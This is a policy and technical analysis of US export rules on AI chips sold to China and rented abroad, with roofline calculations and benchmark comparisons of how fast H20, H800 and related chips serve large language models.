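BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was the first published rule on finished AI chips to include memory bandwidth, and it loosened the controls. It implemented Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200. Under the rule, BIS considers license applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory used in both HBM and graphics cards. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications for chips above either limit.

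Two existing chips, both named in the rule, fall within the limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. The TPP limit alone would have separated these three chips in the same way.

The bandwidth limit affects only how BIS reviews a licence application. Whether a chip needs a licence still depends on the 2023 conditions on TPP and density. If a company that had received no letter designed a chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the published limits would not require a licence for it.

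The other conditions make it harder to repeat the H20 strategy with a stronger chip. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its US sales. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its quota would be zero. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, and a US laboratory must test the chips before export. Applicants must state each chip's memory capacity and link bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit either.

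IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the quota would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s. It also calculates that, if memory is the bottleneck, making 100,000 new H200s could delay 75,000 B200s for American buyers, because an H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same memory. Measured by TPP, the US would lose 1.7 times as much as China gained. Measured by memory bandwidth, the ratio is only 1.25, based on the figures for the two chips. The trade still favours China, but much less so for inference that depends on bandwidth.

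The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express. It did not approve Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*).

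Nvidia's halt in November 2026 also covers the H20. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The terms of the remaining H20 licences make little practical difference for now, since neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government seems to want further shipments.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS changed its position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant" amount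 of computing power, and the same applies if an existing data centre starts doing so later.

The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dividing it by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips that a data centre can offer without a licence, and multiplying by the chip's memory figures gives what that number amounts to for inference:

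| Chip | Chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Combined memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 4,800 | 192 |
| H100 | 757 | 2,500 | 61 |
| H200 | 757 | 3,600 | 107 |
| B200 | 333 | 2,700 | 60 |

A data centre with A100s can therefore provide almost twice the memory bandwidth and over three times the memory of one with H100s before it needs a licence. H20s may not count towards the threshold at all, because the rule covers chips that the TPP and density conditions restrict, and IFP places the H20 in a less strictly controlled category. This probably matters little in practice, since nearly all H20s went to Chinese customers.

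The threshold of 12 million TPP allows 94 servers with eight H200s each, which is low by the standards of AI companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) argues that it is low enough to restrict large inference deployments as well as training. But the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share work and operate as a whole. The chips in a training run have to be connected, but copies of an AI researcher can run separately, so a developer could in principle spread the copies across unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold.

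The rule has other gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. ChinaTalk notes that the rule also does not cover data centres inside the US, but expects BIS to clarify this. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

If BIS enforces the new rule, the effect could be large. In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's April estimate put their share of total AI compute at more than a third. BIS had already blocked one way of adding overseas compute when it returned, without a decision, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres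 in Southeast Asia. Less rented capacity would make the legacy stock inside China more important, because the new rule does not affect chips already there.

### Would a bandwidth limit work?

In its 2025 essay, IFP proposed two ways to control inference chips. BIS could restrict data-centre chips with attached HBM if that HBM would need a licence when exported on its own. Or it could make memory bandwidth a third parameter for finished chips, alongside TPP and density.

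A rule on attached HBM would be simple and would have stopped the H20 and H20-3e. But it would depend on the type of memory more than on how fast a chip can read it. A chip with a single HBM stack and 670 GB/s of bandwidth would need a licence, while a card with GDDR7 graphics memory could reach 1,800 GB/s without one.

A bandwidth limit would apply equally to both kinds of memory, but BIS would have to choose a number. A limit of 4,000 GB/s would stop the H20, but Nvidia could respond with a 3,900 GB/s version that is almost as good. A limit of 6,500 GB/s, the figure in the January rule, would not affect any chip in the legacy stock. To make much difference to inference, the limit would have to be far lower, like the 1,400 GB/s in Intel's letter.

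Nvidia's response to the 2025 letters gives some idea of what would happen. Its next data-centre card for China, the RTX 6000D, used graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, according to Reuters. Nvidia had again built a chip just below the limit, but this time the limit was on memory bandwidth, which matters for inference. If the same limits still apply, the newer RTX Pro 5500, which needs no licence, must also stay below 1,400 GB/s. Each card costs $11,400, so buyers would pay at least $8,100 per TB/s of bandwidth, compared with $2,500 to $3,250 for the H20.

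Buyers can make up for slow cards by buying more of them. Three cards at 1,398 GB/s have slightly more bandwidth than one H20. For large models, though, the cards also need to exchange data, and the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s leaves each of these cards only about 300 GB/s for its links, a third of what the H20 has. Eight RTX Pro 5500s have 672 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V3.1's weights take up 671 GB, leaving almost no room for anything else, so operators would need more than eight cards to run the model.

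Designers could also move data in ways that a limit on DRAM bandwidth does not count. Some inference chips keep model weights in SRAM, a much faster memory on the processor itself. Groq's first chip reads its SRAM at 80 TB/s but holds only 230 megabytes, so storing DeepSeek-V3.1 would take about 2,900 chips. Designers could also put memory elsewhere and reach it through a chip's links. The January rule counts such traffic as link bandwidth, which it does not limit, although BIS would see the figure in the application.

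Developers can get around a bandwidth limit without changing the chip, either by storing weights in 4 bits or by using compact attention methods like DeepSeek's. BIS would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to hold a chip's output constant, and a lower limit would not reduce what Chinese companies can do with the H20s they already own.

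## When does writing text depend on memory bandwidth, and when on arithmetic?

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, claimed that the H20 runs models over 20% faster than the H100. At the time, Nvidia had samples of the H20 but hadn't started mass production. According to its specifications, the H20 fetches data 19% faster than the H100 but calculates 85% slower. It can therefore run a model slightly faster or much slower, depending on how much calculation the model does with each byte it fetches.

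### The roofline model

A chip fetches bytes from memory and calculates with them at the same time, and whichever takes longer sets the pace. The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. Multiplying this by the memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per second that the memory can keep supplied with data, so:

*attainable speed = min (peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)*

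Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of speed against intensity climbs in a straight line and then flattens. The corner is the chip's ridge point, which equals its peak arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth. A task is memory-bound below the ridge point and arithmetic-bound above it. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating inference, points out that the same operation can be memory-bound on one chip and arithmetic-bound on another.

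With 8-bit numbers, the H20's ridge point is 296 / 4.0 = 74 operations per byte. The H800's, like the H100's, is 1,979 / 3.35 = 591. Below 74 operations per byte, both the H20 and the H800 are memory-bound, and the H20 is 19% faster. Above 74, the H20 stays at its top speed, while the H800 keeps getting faster until 591. The two chips are equally fast at 296 / 3.35 ≈ 88 operations per byte, and above 591 the H20 runs at 15% of the H800's speed.

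So the H20 is faster only on work that needs fewer than 88 operations per byte, and by 19% at most. A gain of "over 20%" would need another cause too, such as the H20's larger memory, which leaves room for bigger batches.

### Weights: the batch decides

Processing a token takes two operations for every weight it uses. With 8-bit weights, a batch of *B* tokens therefore takes 2*B* operations per byte of weights. The H20 reaches its ridge point when 2*B* = 74, or at a batch of 37 tokens. The H800 reaches its ridge point at about 295 tokens.

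The A100's 8-bit arithmetic handles only whole numbers, but the chip can store weights in 8 bits and convert them to 16 bits before calculating. Its ridge point is then 312 / 2.0 = 156 operations per byte, or 78 tokens. If the model is accurate enough with 8-bit whole numbers, the A100 calculates twice as fast and the ridge point rises to 156 tokens.

| Tokens per weight fetched | H20 speed relative to H800 | A100, 16-bit arithmetic | A100, 8-bit whole numbers |
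|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or fewer | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 295 or more | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The A100 is never faster than the H800, but it is faster than the H20, a much newer chip, above 74 tokens per weight. The H20 and H800 columns stay the same if the model uses 16-bit numbers throughout, because each weight then takes twice as many bytes and the chips do arithmetic at half the speed. Storing weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8 halves the thresholds, so the H20 would lose its lead over the H800 at 22 tokens per weight.

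In an ordinary model, every output stream uses every weight, and the two chips reach the same speed at 44 streams. A mixture of experts needs far more streams. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes one token in 32. It therefore takes about 1,400 streams to give each expert 44 tokens, and about 9,400 to bring an H800 to its ridge point.

A server with 65 long-running research agents is far below those numbers. Each expert would get about two tokens per step, and both chips would spend almost all of the step fetching weights. Every token uses the matrices around the attention part, so these would process all 65 tokens, but they contain so few weights that they add little to the time.

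Large operators can collect more tokens per expert by spreading one copy of the model over many servers, but the tokens then have to travel over the network to reach their experts. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese AI company StepFun, calculates what share of its experts a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions must activate per token for the network to deliver enough tokens to keep the chips at full arithmetic speed. If each stream has to produce 20 tokens per second, the minimum is 5.8% on an H800, 3.1% on an A800 and 0.7% on an H20. DeepSeek-V3 activates about 3.5%, which is enough for the A800 and H20 but not for the H800.

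The H20 can thus reach its peak arithmetic speed where the H800, whose peak is higher, may not. DeepSeek has workarounds, such as restricting which experts a token may use, but StepFun warns that the expert layers could still cost two or three times as much on an H800 as theory predicts.

### The KV cache: the attention design decides

In attention, the model compares a query with the keys in the KV cache to measure how relevant each earlier token is, and retrieves content from the matching values. Each layer has many heads that do this in parallel, each with its own query.

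The intensity of this work depends on how many heads use each number the chip fetches. Batching doesn't raise it, because each stream has its own cache, so doubling the streams doubles both the bytes and the operations. (Streams that begin with identical text could share that part of the cache, if the software supports it.) A longer context doesn't raise it either, since it also adds bytes and operations in proportion.

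In multi-head attention, the original design, every head has its own keys and values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) calculates that this gives about one operation per byte with 16-bit numbers, far below the H100's 16-bit ridge point of 295. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache and raises the intensity to roughly the number of query heads in a group, or double that with an 8-bit cache. Very large groups make the model worse, which limits how far designers can raise the intensity this way.

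Multi-head latent attention (MLA) is DeepSeek's compact design. It replaces the separate keys and values with one compressed vector per token. In DeepSeek-V3 the vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position. The server could expand the vector into full keys and values for all 128 heads, but that would bring back the large cache. Instead, it multiplies the expansion matrices into the queries and outputs, which lets every head work directly with the compressed vector. Each of the 512 numbers then serves 128 heads, and serves each of them twice, once as part of a key and once as part of a value. With 16-bit numbers, the intensity is:

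*128 × (2 × 512 + 64) / (512 + 64) ≈ 242 operations per byte*

MLA reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) reports that MLA fetches 3.56 times fewer numbers than a grouped design with eight sets of keys and values, but performs 4.25 times as many operations, so its intensity is 15 times as high. This suits chips with strong arithmetic and moderate bandwidth, and *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up MLA, lists the H800 as one of them.

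### Which chip is cheapest for which model

StepFun designed its Step-3 model to have an intensity between these extremes. With an 8-bit cache, its attention performs 128 operations per byte, compared with 32 for Alibaba's grouped-query model Qwen3 and 512 for DeepSeek-V3 (by a slightly simpler count than the one above). The ridge points are 74 for the H20, 156 for the A800 and 591 for the H800.

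*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* turns these figures into costs. It assumes rental prices of $2.00 an hour for an H800, $0.80 for an H20 and $0.75 for an A800, and takes the A800 to calculate in 16 bits. Adding its costs for attention and for the other layers gives these totals, in dollars per million tokens written:

| Model | Context (tokens) | H800 | H20 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,000 | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0.146 |
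| DeepSeek-V3 | 32,000 | 0.211 | 0.496 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 8,000 | 0.143 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 32,000 | 0.535 | 0.206 | 0.357 |
| Step-3 | 8,000 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Step-3 | 32,000 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.156 |

DeepSeek-V3 is cheapest on the H800 and Qwen3 on the H20. Step-3 costs about the same on an H20 as on an A800. StepFun had an obvious interest in making its own model, Step-3, look good, but anyone can check the calculation because it uses only chip specifications, prices and model dimensions.

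Much of the H20's appeal in this table comes from its low rent. An owner who wants to know how many copies a chip can run needs speed instead, and taking the prices out gives a less flattering result:

| Model | H20 speed relative to H800, 8,000 tokens | Same, 32,000 tokens | A800 speed relative to H800, 8,000 tokens | Same, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
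| Qwen3 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Step-3 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The H20 does best with Qwen3, but even then it is only 4% faster than the H800 at a context of 32,000 tokens, and it is slower at 8,000. StepFun assumes batches large enough that arithmetic limits the speed of everything except attention, and an H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H800 to do that non-attention work. Attention takes a larger share of the time as the context grows, so by the same method the H20's lead would reach about 14% at 100,000 tokens.

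If the expert layers of DeepSeek-V3 take three times as long on an H800 as they would in theory, the H20's relative speed at 8,000 tokens would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23.

Running attention on H20s and the remaining layers on H800s can work better than using either chip alone. StepFun calculates that this would lower the cost of Step-3 at 32,000 tokens to $0.129. But China has about thirteen H20s for every H800, so H800s would run out first in most such arrangements.

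### When the software wastes the bandwidth

StepFun also measured single attention layers, and the H20 was slower than the roofline model predicts. With four chips, 256 streams and contexts of 32,000 tokens, one layer of Qwen3's attention took 1,391 microseconds on H800s and 3,042 on H20s. In theory, memory bandwidth limits this work on both chips, and the H20s should have finished first. One layer of DeepSeek-V3's attention took 1,125 microseconds on H800s and 4,817 on H20s.

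The software is probably at fault. At full bandwidth, an H20 should fetch Qwen3's cache in this test in about 1,070 microseconds, so the program used only about a third of the chip's bandwidth. Hopper chips multiply matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and Qwen3's groups of 16 query heads each fill only a quarter of a block. A program that doesn't work around this does four times the necessary arithmetic. Unlike the H800, the H20 doesn't have enough spare arithmetic capacity to do the extra work without slowing down.

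Meng and Pan tested a different program, from Tencent's HPC-Ops library, on groups of the same size. It reached 88% of the theoretical limit on an H20-3e and ran 35% faster there than on an H800. That is close to the 43% speedup expected of a purely memory-bound task, since the H20-3e has 43% more bandwidth. An H20 can use its bandwidth to run faster, but only with software that suits the chip.

### Reworking DeepSeek's attention for the H20-3e

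Meng and Pan mainly wanted to let DeepSeek-V3.1 run in a form that suits either kind of chip. Their design, group-query latent attention (GQLA), keeps the compressed vector but makes groups of heads share the matrices that expand it. They sorted the model's 128 heads into eight groups of 16 heads that behave similarly. A server can then run the model in the compact form, as DeepSeek does, or expand the cache into eight sets of keys and values and use grouped-query attention. The two forms give identical results apart from rounding.

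The expanded cache takes 5,120 bytes per token and layer instead of 1,152, but the intensity falls from 242 operations per byte to 16. The H20-3e's ridge point for 16-bit numbers is 31, so attention goes from heavily arithmetic-bound to memory-bound. In tests of one layer on a single chip, with a context of 8,192 tokens, this roughly doubled the H20-3e's speed:

| Chip | Compact form (thousand tokens/s) | Expanded form (thousand tokens/s) |
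|---|---|---|
| H800 | 261 | 75 |
| H20-3e | 47 | 101 |

When each chip runs the form of the model that suits it better, the H20-3e reaches only 39% of the H800's speed, despite its higher bandwidth. To use that bandwidth, it has to run a form that fetches more than four times as much data per token. Counting chips by bandwidth assumes that they all run the same form of a model, but an H800 owner can choose the form that needs less data.

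When a server splits each stream's attention across its eight chips, the expanded form takes less memory per chip than the compact form. Each chip stores only its own group in the expanded form, at 640 bytes per token and layer, but must store all 1,152 bytes in the compact form. On eight H20-3e chips, the expanded form raised the whole model's output by 22 to 35% with equal batches. At 16,000 tokens of input, using the freed memory to increase the batch from 40 streams to 72 raised the gain to 50%.

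Some of that gain may again come from better software. The program for the compact form handled about 95,000 tokens per second on an H20-3e whether the chip had 64, 32 or 16 heads to process, although 16 heads need only a quarter of the arithmetic of 64. A program that always computes full blocks of 64 rows would be expected to behave this way. A better program might narrow the gap between the two forms.

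However, the new attention had little opportunity to help in this test, because each request had at least 8,000 tokens of input and only 512 of output. With 16,000 tokens of input, the server finished a request about every 2.6 seconds, and processing the input alone would have taken about one second at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. Agents that write more for each token they read should gain more from the new attention.

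The conversion also makes the model worse, but it's unclear by how much. Its average score on eight standard tests barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 3.21 to 6.05. The tests are mostly short questions on knowledge and common sense, and none involves writing software or keeping track of a long task, both of which a research agent needs to do. Further training brought three smaller converted models back to within 0.22 points of their original averages, but Meng and Pan didn't retrain DeepSeek-V3.1.

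### Models that read less of the past

Newer models use several methods to avoid reading the full cache at every step. Sparse attention uses a small index to pick the most relevant earlier tokens and reads only those. Sliding-window attention reads only the most recent tokens. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with every token.

*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes how three 2026 models use these methods. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps full attention in 12 of its 108 layers and uses a form of linear attention in the rest. Google's Gemma 4 keeps full attention in 10 of its 60 layers, and the other 50 attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. In GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, each layer attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens, and the model makes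 a new selection every four layers.

They find that attention in all three models is memory-bound during decode, at any batch size and context length. But this finding is for Rubin, a newer Nvidia chip with a ridge point of 758 operations per byte, and it may not hold for the H20, whose ridge point is a tenth of that. Linear attention and the index scan perform about two operations per byte with 8-bit numbers, so they are memory-bound on any of these chips. GLM-5.2, however, stores its selected tokens in the same compressed layout as DeepSeek-V3, and attention over them probably performs enough operations per byte to be arithmetic-bound on the H20.

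DeepSeek has shrunk the cache itself. At a context of one million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in a later, smaller model, the part of the cache that grows with the context takes only 890 bytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 89 megabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3.1. V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per written token increases by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

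With so little cache to fetch, which chip is faster now depends on batch size rather than attention. The small cache also allows far bigger batches. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion main weights for each token it writes. If its experts are about as sparse as that ratio suggests, the H800 would match the H20 at around 1,500 streams, and a server with eight H20-3e chips might have room for several thousand contexts of 100,000 tokens. Filling that room would increase the H20s' output, but the same number of H800s with enough memory could produce much more.

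The same model uses 8 billion weights per input token, less than a quarter as many as DeepSeek-V3.1. This reduces the arithmetic in prefill, where the H20 is weakest.

### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding makes writing text depend even less on memory bandwidth. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step, much as it would process input. If the predictions are right, the text advances by several tokens in that step. Tschand and colleagues assume an average of 3.2 tokens per step for one method, EAGLE-3.

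Checking several tokens per stream multiplies the arithmetic done per byte fetched, for both weights and attention, because each byte is used for all of those tokens. On a memory-bound chip, this extra arithmetic adds almost no time. With 20 streams on an ordinary model, an H20 is 19% faster than an H800. If each stream has four tokens to check, every weight is used for 80 tokens, and the H20 falls to 55% of the H800's speed.

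Even the H800 has little spare arithmetic capacity when it runs DeepSeek's attention. Meng and Pan predicted that an H800 using the compact form would process 22% more tokens if it checked two tokens per step instead of one, but they measured a gain of only 4%. On an H20-3e using the expanded form, the gain was 44%. These figures include tokens that the model would later reject, so the gain in finished text is smaller.

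On an arithmetic-bound chip, rejected guesses waste time that could have gone to other streams. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* advises caution because the layers outside attention have to process every guess, right or wrong. V4.1-Flash takes the helper's confidence into account when scheduling checks, which should reduce the waste. An H20 running large batches may still work best with very few guesses.

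### How to count an H20

Agents also read, and an H20 takes 6.7 times as long as an H800 to process input text (prefill). Even if the H20 has its full 19% advantage in writing, it is slower overall when prefill would take more than about 3% of the H800's time on the same work. If prefill would take 10% of that time, the H20 works at 70% of the H800's overall speed.

Counting H20s by bandwidth is therefore right only when three conditions hold. The model must use grouped-query attention or something with similarly low arithmetic intensity, each weight must be applied to fewer than about 44 tokens per step, and other chips must do nearly all the prefill. Long contexts and very sparse experts make the second condition easy to meet, and an owner with some H800s or A100s can meet the third. With DeepSeek-V3's attention, when each chip handles its own streams, H20s should be counted by arithmetic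 even when generating text.

China's 1.5 million H20s can therefore write text about as fast as 250,000 H800s when running DeepSeek-V3, and about as fast as 1.5 million H800s when running Qwen3 with 32,000 tokens of context. The choice of model matters less for the A100 and A800, which run at 16% to 60% of an H800's speed. The lower figure rises to 32% if the model works acceptably with 8-bit integers.

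## How fast do these chips serve large models in practice?

In published results for DeepSeek's 2025 models, an H20 generates text about 30 to 36% as fast as an H800. The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth, so its relative generation speed is closer to the arithmetic figure, though at least twice as high. Coding agents, the closest thing to research agents for which data has been published, take in far more text than they generate. Their speed on an H20 therefore depends mostly on how much of that input the server can avoid processing.

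### The same model on H20s and H800s

The best figures for the H800 come from DeepSeek's service. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's statistics for 24 hours in February 2025, when DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on an average of 1,814 H800s. R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason at length. The service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each response was generated at 20 to 22 tokens per second, with an average context of about 5,000 tokens.

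DeepSeek assigned some servers to prefill and others to decode. Each decode server generated 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. Counting the prefill chips too, the average was about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. Together, the chips could serve about 93,000 streams at once at 21 tokens per second each.

For the H20, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group serves R1. SGLang is open-source software for running models. Its developers also tested V3 on H100s, which match the H800 except for their faster links, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) compares the results with DeepSeek's. All of these systems did most of their arithmetic in 8 bits:

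| Chip and setting | Context (tokens) | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Ant Group | 4,096 | 2,060 | 675 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | about 5,000 | 4,030 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 4,096 | 7,840 | 2,320 |
| H100, SGLang test | about 4,000 | 6,290 | 2,170 |

The live service is the fairest comparison for decode because Ant Group's streams also ran at 21 tokens per second. The H20 reaches 36% of the H800's speed in that comparison and 29% of the speed in DeepSeek's test. At those ratios, China's 1.5 million H20s could generate tokens as fast as 430,000 to 550,000 H800s running the same model. The theoretical calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gave only 250,000.

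The prefill figures suggest that the H20 does better than expected from its peak arithmetic speed because it uses a larger share of that speed. Leaving attention aside, Ant Group's H20s reached 52% of their peak, while DeepSeek's H800s reached 29% in the test and 15% in the live service. A faster chip loses more potential computation when it has to wait for the network or for another chip whose experts have more tokens to process.

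Some of the difference may also come from software. Ant Group's results are seven months newer than DeepSeek's, and its engineers had rewritten attention to run in 8 bits instead of the 16 that DeepSeek used. That change raised decode output by 17% at a batch of 56 streams per chip. An H800 with the same improvements would probably have a larger lead.

### Faster copies, fewer tokens

Ant Group offers three service levels, which show how much output an H20 gives up when each stream has to run faster:

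| Streams per chip | Tokens/s per stream | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 423 |
| 32 | 21 | 675 |
| 48 | 15 | 714 |

Going from 32 streams to 48 adds only 6% to output, so the chip is close to its limit at 32. Speculative decoding gives further evidence that arithmetic capacity sets this limit. With one stream per chip, checking four tokens per step instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 streams, the same change cut output from 675 to 554 tokens per second, because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity for checking wrong guesses.

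Newer models can run well on these chips too. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports on a model with 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. Engineers from Ant Group and the SGLang community ran its decode phase on H20-3e chips. They stored the experts' weights in 4 bits, calculated in 8, and used speculative decoding. On groups of 32 chips, each chip wrote this many tokens per second:

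| Input length (tokens) | 1 stream per chip | 4 streams | 16 streams | 32 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75 | 236 | 564 | 703 |
| 128,000 | 70 | 213 | 488 | – |
| 256,000 | 70 | 208 | 458 | – |
| 1 million | 67 | 177 | – | – |

Long contexts slow the chips surprisingly little. With 16 streams per chip, output falls by 19% when the input grows from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The likely reason is that DeepSeek's newer attention method keeps a much smaller cache.

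The engineers' software improvements also raised the same chips' output with 32 short streams from 320 to 703 tokens per second. Better software can therefore double the output of existing H20s, although part of this gain came from storing the weights in fewer bits.

The H20-3e compares best with the B300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with extra memory, when a server runs a single stream. Eight H20-3e chips generated 271 tokens per second, 71% of the 384 generated by a server of B300s, even though the B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed in the formats used. But someone who wants thousands of copies of a model would rarely run one stream per server, because the H20-3e then produces only 34 tokens per second per chip, about a twentieth of its output with 32 streams.

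### Why benchmarks disagree

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tests R1 on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 1,388 tokens per second per chip when each stream gets 30 tokens per second. This total includes input, so output is about 154 tokens per second. At the same stream speed, its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a total of 116 tokens per second per chip, of which about 13 are output.

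The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, and a difference that small can't explain a twelvefold gap. Memory capacity probably explains some of it, since R1's weights don't fit on eight H100s. The setup must matter too, because SGLang's developers got 2,785 output tokens per second from each H100 used for decode. They used 72 chips for that phase, fed them inputs of 2,000 tokens, and let each stream slow to about 11 tokens per second.

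Ranking chips by different teams' results can be misleading, as Ant Group's figures show. Based on those figures, an H20 that divided its time between prefill and decode to handle SemiAnalysis's mix of input and output would generate about 160 tokens per second, at 35 tokens per second per stream. That would match the H200, which has more than six times the arithmetic speed and 20% more bandwidth. The estimate favors the H20 because it uses prefill speeds for shorter inputs and ignores queues. Even so, good software can evidently make up for much of a chip's hardware disadvantage.

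None of these speeds carries over directly to the A100, which can't calculate in FP8.

### Reading 100,000 new tokens

Prefill is arithmetic-bound because a server uses each weight it fetches for many tokens. With an input of 100,000 tokens, an average expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes about 3,100 of them, and an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 tokens per expert.

The work has two parts. Passing 100,000 tokens through the model's weights takes 74 billion operations each, or 7.4 × 10¹⁵ in total. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which makes 100,000² / 2 = 5 billion pairs. In the form usual for prefill, each of the 128 heads uses 192 numbers per key and 128 per value, so one pair requires:

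*2 × 128 heads × (192 + 128) × 61 layers ≈ 5 million operations*

That adds 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. For servers with eight chips running at peak speed, the times are:

| Part of the work | H20 server | H800 server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in 8 bits | 3.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Attention, in 16 bits | 21.1 s | 3.2 s |
| **Total** | **24.2 s** | **3.6 s** |

If real servers reached the same share of peak speed as in the short tests above (52% for the H20 and 29% for the H800), an H20 server would take about 47 seconds to read a history of this length, and an H800 server about 12 seconds. In 47 seconds, eight H20s could instead write about 250,000 tokens in short contexts. A server that had to reread a history this long before every reply would have little time for anything else.

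DeepSeek has since greatly reduced the chip time needed to read long inputs. LMSYS measured 8.0 seconds for V4-Pro to read 128,000 tokens on 16 H20s, and 43.7 seconds to read a million tokens on 32 H20s. Reading the 128,000 tokens took about a quarter of the chip time per token estimated here for V3, even though V4-Pro uses more weights for each token.

### What agents read

An agent calls its model again after every tool result, and each call includes the whole history so far. SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from sessions it recorded of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays the timing and length of those sessions with artificial text. According to *AgentX Methodology*, the median request in the 393 published sessions has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, a ratio of 320 to 1.

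Other coding traffic also reads far more tokens than it writes. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the median call in production data from GitHub Copilot reads 68,000 tokens and writes 247. DeepSeek's service, which handled a lot of ordinary chat, read fewer than four tokens for each one it wrote.

Nearly all of an agent's input repeats what the model has already read. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from earlier calls and processes only the text after the matching prefix. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose its sessions, 99% of input came from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives an example of a request, late in a session, that takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390.

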